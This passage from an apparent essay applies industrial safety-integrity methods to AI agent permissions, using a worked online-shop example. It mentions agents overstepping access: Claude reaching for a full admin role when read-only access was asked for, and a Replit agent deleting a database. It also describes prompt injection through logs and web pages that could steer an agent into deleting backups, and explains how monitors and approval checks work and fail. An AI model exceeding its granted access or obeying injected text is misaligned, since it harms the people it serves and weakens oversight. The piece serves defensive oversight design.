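A second problem is the timing of reviews. Reavis suggests that a level 1 system might need only an annual review and a level 4 system a weekly one. But a level 1 system depends entirely on the people who approve its actions. Anthropic's testers became much less careful within a single session, so a year is a long time to go without checking that approval still works.

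### From safety integrity levels to permissions

Every method for assigning SILs starts with a particular accident and an estimate of how bad it could be. For agents, this means grading each tool call by its worst credible consequence, not by the agent's label, which can be badly misleading. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Automated checking stopped it, but grading the agent as a "billing reader" would have missed the danger.

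The grade has to depend on the details of the call, such as the destination, the amount or the files affected, and not just on the name of the tool. For example, an agent uses the same command to upload code to a company's private repository and to publish it to the world.

Which failures are credible depends on who can influence the agent. If the agent reads only a temperature sensor, the team can concentrate on the mistakes it is likely to make. If it reads emails or web pages, an attacker may be able to choose its next tool call. The team should then assume the agent could make the worst call its access rights allow, even if it never made a similar one in testing.

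Reversibility should lower the grade only if someone will notice the mistake and undo it in time:

loss = cost per minute × (minutes until someone notices + minutes to undo)

Suppose an online shop loses $2,000 for every minute its website is down. If a monitor detects a bad settings change in two minutes and restores the old settings in three more, the shop loses $10,000. If the same change happens at night and the site stays down for eight hours, the shop loses $960,000, even though the change is just as reversible.

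Human approval should lower the requirements only as far as the measured miss rate justifies. A reviewer who misses half of the dangerous calls halves the risk, which is useful but less than the tenfold reduction of one SIL. A company that has never measured the miss rate should assume it is 100% when deciding what other protection it needs. That may be unfair to a careful reviewer, but the experiments give little reason to assume a rate close to 10%.

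Automated checks need the same treatment. Claude Code's check runs on another Anthropic model by default, and models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes. Anthropic removes one shared cause of mistakes by keeping web pages and file contents out of what Claude Code sends to the checking model, so instructions hidden in them can't reach that model directly. If Anthropic's servers return no decision, Claude Code refuses the action. That is sensible, but it doesn't help when the check wrongly approves an action.

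Advice that people follow immediately should count as control. The US military already treats a display as control if the operator must immediately carry out a predetermined action. The same reasoning applies when people act immediately without being required to, because they don't use the available time to catch mistakes.

Finally, the strictest requirement for any of an agent's functions should apply to the whole agent, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. The IEC applies this rule to systems with several safety functions, and it suits agents well. Separate access rights make two functions independent, provided that an agent without the right to delete can't have another agent delete something for it. An instruction such as "use the deletion tool only when asked" isn't enough, because the same model may misunderstand or ignore it.

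### An infrastructure agent

Suppose the online shop has an agent that looks after its servers. It reads logs, adds or removes servers by itself, deletes old backups, and recommends database changes, which an engineer has to approve.

Most of the examples so far involve injuries, but these methods also cover financial losses. The IEC notes that engineers can use IEC 61508 for systems that protect equipment or products. The Department of Defense's severity scale classifies a loss of less than $100,000 as negligible, one of $100,000 to $1 million as marginal, and anything larger as at least critical.

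| Function | Worst credible loss | Severity | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads logs | None by itself | Does not matter | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends a database change | $960,000 | Marginal | 4 | 4 |
| Adds or removes servers | $960,000 | Marginal | 2 | 3 |
| Deletes backups | Several million dollars | At least critical | 1 | 1 |

**Reading logs** changes nothing, and any conclusion the agent draws from them counts as part of the recommendation. The agent can read them freely as long as they contain no passwords or customer data. But logs are not a trusted source. Web servers record the addresses that visitors request, so an outsider can put text into a log by requesting an address that contains it.

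**Recommending a change.** A bad database setting could take the site down overnight. But the engineer can reject the recommendation, and the shop keeps running if nobody acts on it, so the function belongs to category 4. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing, so the developer might give the agent several hundred past incidents and count the recommendations that would have caused an outage.

**Adding or removing servers.** A separate monitor watches the site and restores the previous settings if the site slows down, which puts this function in category 2. Using the monitor to lower the severity too would count it twice, so the loss is still $960,000, the cost if the monitor fails at night. The resulting index of 3 requires an analysis of requirements and architecture and in-depth testing. The agent could then make these changes without approval, within a limit such as one server in ten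 at a time.

**Deleting backups.** If the database later fails, the shop can't recover its orders and customer accounts. Nobody can undo the deletion, so the index is 1 whether the loss is critical or catastrophic. Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, which nobody can do meaningfully for a large language model, so the shop should not let the agent delete backups.

An approval prompt wouldn't solve this problem, since category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard. The Department of Defense also doesn't let engineers record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings. The shop can eliminate this hazard by taking the deletion tool away from the agent. An ordinary program, which engineers can check line by line, could delete backups after 90 days instead.

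If the shop insisted on using the agent, it could choose storage that keeps deleted backups for another 30 days and doesn't let the agent shorten this period. If a person or program checked the deletions during that time, the function might move to category 2. The index would then be 2 for a critical loss, but still 1 for a catastrophic one. Even index 2 requires a design analysis, which is hard to perform on a language model.

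All of this assumes the four functions are separate. If one agent performs all four with a single set of access rights, index 1 applies to everything, including reading the logs. Text written by an outsider in a log could lead the agent to delete the backups, so the strict treatment is reasonable.

The shop could separate the functions by giving the log reader only one tool, a form with two fields: the name of a server and one of five standard problems. A second program would take the form and decide what to do. An attacker could still cause a false report, but couldn't pass on an instruction to delete anything.

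### When the engineers approve everything

Suppose the engineers at first reject or revise 8% of the recommended database changes, and a test shows they miss one in ten dangerous ones. Missing one in ten is better than the reviewers did in any of the experiments described earlier. A year later, the engineers approve every recommendation, usually within a few seconds.

The unchanged-execution rate is normally weak evidence of the miss rate. But if people approve every recommendation, the miss rate is 100% as long as at least one was wrong. Each recommendation then has the same effect as a command, so it should move to category 2 if the monitor can also reverse a database change, and to category 1 otherwise. For a marginal loss, the index is 3 in both cases.

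The arithmetic of protection layers shows the change more clearly. Suppose the agent recommends 2,000 changes a year, 1% are wrong, and one in 20 of the wrong ones would take the site down. Without review, the shop can expect one such outage a year. If it tolerates one in 20 years, it needs an automatic check on the proposed settings:

| | Engineers miss 10% | Engineers approve everything |
|---|---|---|
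| Control category | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Index | 4 | 3 |
| Risk to accept if the developer skips the required work | Low | Medium |
| Outages a year without an automatic check | 0.1 | 1 |
| Permitted failure probability of the check | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Level of the check | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 |

The model and its recommendations are the same as a year earlier. But the developer now has to analyse the requirements and architecture, and the shop needs a check that fails at most one time in 20 instead of one in two. The requirements for the other three functions have not changed.

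The index can move further when losses are larger. If the worst outage cost more than $1 million and the recommendation had still been in category 4, the index would go from 4 to 2 or 1. On the strict reading, the recommendation would have been in category 3 from the start, so the index would go from 3 to 2 or 1.

The Department of Defense doesn't explicitly require this reclassification, because its categories depend on what protection is available, not on whether people use it. It does require the office responsible for a system to keep reviewing its hazards after it enters service, including when the users, software or connections to other systems change. Requiring a review when people start to rely on the system more or less goes slightly beyond the text, but seems consistent with its purpose.

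The shop could also try to make the review work again. It could have the agent recommend only the 50 most important changes a year, and have an engineer write down a preferred setting before seeing the agent's. If a new test then showed a low miss rate, the recommendation could go back to category 4.

A company needs a way to notice when reliance has changed. Sensible triggers for a review include a jump in the approval rate, a new version of the model, turnover among reviewers and a new option to approve calls in batches. Permissions could also expire after, say, six months. Someone would then have to look at the evidence before renewing them, and forgotten permissions would not stay in place.

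### Measuring the miss rate in service

IMDA recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight is effective, but sets no minimum standard for reviewers. A company can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting errors or by checking a sample of what they approved.

Anthropic's experiment shows how to plant errors safely. The software changed only the text of the request that testers saw, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. A company could do the same with its own staff, tell them in advance to expect occasional tests, and reveal each planted error as soon as they respond.

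As with the alarm drills, reviewers have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to support a miss rate of 10% or less. If they miss one, the company needs 46 planted errors in total, and if they miss two, it needs 61. Catching five out of five is enough to support the weaker claim that they miss no more than half.

The planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. Suppose ten engineers together review 200 calls a day and one call in 200 is a planted error. The team would see 29 planted errors in 29 working days, but each engineer would take 290 working days to see that many. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly how well its team catches errors, but not whether a particular engineer approves everything.

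Some planted errors should come late in a session, when Anthropic's testers caught only about 5%. They should also resemble mistakes the agent makes, because reviewers who spot a command to erase a disk may still overlook a plausible setting that is ten times too high. The auditors in Panama used tests that were too simple, trying the planning program only with simple shielding blocks.

Audits avoid this problem because they deal with real errors. Suppose engineers approved 4,900 calls and rejected 100. An independent colleague examines 300 of the approved calls, using the system's own records instead of the agent's summaries, and finds three that were wrong. This suggests about 49 wrong calls among all 4,900. If 21 of the rejected calls were also wrong, the estimated miss rate is:

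49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70%

Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 87%. Even a 33% miss rate would rule out a tenfold credit. The actual rate may also be higher than the estimate, because the auditor can find only mistakes that leave a trace or that a second person recognises.

A company that can afford both methods should use both, because planted errors are easy to count but artificial, while audits find real errors but only a few. Neither has to interrupt the agent's work for long. Reviewing 29 planted errors at 33 seconds each takes about 16 minutes. Most of the effort goes into inventing realistic errors and building software that reliably stops them from taking effect.

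### Approving the exact action

A low miss rate is of little use if the agent then does something the reviewer didn't approve. An agent turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and each call into a command with specific values. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer may have approved an earlier version of an action than the one the system carries out. Circumstances can also change between approval and execution.

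Suppose an engineer approves the command "delete backups older than 90 days" when 12 files match. Before the command runs, a fault sets the server's clock forward by a year. All 400 backups now appear older than 90 days, and the command deletes them. The engineer made no mistake, and the agent ran the command as approved. If the engineer had approved deleting only those 12 files by name, the other backups would not have been lost.

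Wu and colleagues propose fixing every detail of an action before anyone decides whether to allow it. If the action is approved, the system may issue a single-use permit for that action only. Just before execution, the software checks again that the action and the relevant conditions haven't changed. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence is a reason to refuse.

Wu and colleagues built a small single-use permit system for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permit arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. The result shows that the software can prevent an agent from paying twice on one approval. They stress that it doesn't show that the system is ready for real use or that the person approved the right thing. The permit also gives no protection if the agent has another way to make the payment.

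Claude Code partly follows a similar principle. To allow a blocked action, a user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Force-pushing, for example, can overwrite a project's shared history, and "You can force-push" doesn't allow it unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers one action. Claude Code can also refuse to run a command that another program changed after Anthropic's servers reviewed it.

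Prohibitions need to be just as precise. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything, the automated check treats this as a reason to block a deployment. But the check rereads the conversation each time, and the software shortens long conversations, so the prohibition can disappear. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead. Replit's user relied on an instruction given in conversation before the agent deleted his database.

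The reviewer also has to see the action itself, because someone who approves "tidy up old backups" is approving a summary that may not match the command. *Never the Number* describes a database system in which conventional software turns the confirmed question into a query, and Wu requires the same question to produce the same query every time. An agent could follow this rule for routine jobs by running a fixed program for each, but the reviewer has to read the command for anything else.

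### Cost and approval fatigue

Few companies will want to classify every tool call, and strict permissions slow people down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software, but the difference may help explain why users turn permission prompts off.

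Classification is less work than it sounds, because most calls fall into a few groups. A company can allow all reads from trusted sources, forbid the few calls it never needs, and study only the rest. In the online shop example, the most dangerous function was also the easiest to take away from the agent.

Requiring approval for more calls can reduce safety, since people check less carefully when they have to approve a lot. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals a day take 110 minutes. If the company automates the routine ones and leaves five, an engineer can spend five minutes on each and still save 85 minutes a day. IMDA likewise considers it impractical at scale for humans to continuously oversee everything agents do.

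IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, but a short request helps only if the reviewer can still see from it what the action will do. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved more than twice as many unsafe requests with a short description as with the best display.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own testers rarely caught dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that finding if people review a handful of important changes rather than a long run of routine requests, and do so in addition to the automated check.

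### Harmless calls that add up

Grading an agent's tool calls one by one can miss harm that comes from a series of them. Suppose a shop has 30 backups and lets an agent delete one a day. Each deletion looks harmless because plenty of other backups remain. But if the program that makes new backups has silently stopped, none will be left after a month.

Limiting the result works better here than limiting the call. The storage system could refuse any deletion that leaves fewer than seven backups from the past month. Similarly, a company could cap an agent's total weekly spending as well as the size of each payment.

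Other chains can leak information. An agent may read a confidential file in one step and send an innocent-looking attachment in another. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data can move through a system, and a similar map can show where confidential data might leave it. The automatic safeguard that Hossain and colleagues tested did this while the agent was running.

Claude Code's check also blocks some calls because of what they will cause later. For example, it stops the agent from saving a change to a project's automated scripts if the scripts would then send passwords elsewhere the next time they run. When the agent delegates work to another agent, the check examines the task beforehand, each action and the finished work. The check still can't catch every harmful combination of actions, because nobody can list them all in advance.

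When several agents work together, a mistake can also spread. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order far too much or too little. The first agent only provides information, but its worst credible consequence includes what the other agents do with that information, so a company that grades it as an adviser would underestimate the risk.

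### False precision

An index or a SIL can make a guess look like a measurement. In the shop's calculation, the 1% share of wrong recommendations was an assumption. If the share were 0.3%, the automatic check would need no SIL, even though the engineers approve everything. At 10%, it would need SIL 2.

Small changes near the boundaries between classes can matter just as much. An eight-hour outage costs the shop $960,000, which counts as marginal. Another forty minutes would bring the loss to $1.04 million, which is at least critical, and the index for adding or removing servers would drop from 3 to 2 or lower.

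The military's dollar amounts may not suit other organisations. A loss of $90,000 is negligible to the military but could ruin a small business. The Department of Defense allows different definitions if the responsible authority formally approves them, and a company should likewise set its own amounts. It should do this before it classifies anything, because afterwards it can too easily choose amounts that produce the classifications it wants.

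These problems are a good reason to treat the numbers as rough estimates. A team can calculate the result for the best and worst plausible values, and choose the stricter level if the two results lead to different levels. Often the exact values don't matter. The shop shouldn't let its agent delete backups whether the loss would be $2 million or $20 million, and it can let the agent read the logs without calculating anything.

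A team can also use the numbers to see which facts it most needs to find out. If the level of the check depends mainly on how often the agent is wrong, the shop should test the agent on more past incidents before spending money on a better check. Sorting agents only by autonomy wouldn't reveal this, since the agent's autonomy is the same whether it is wrong once in ten recommendations or once in 1,000.
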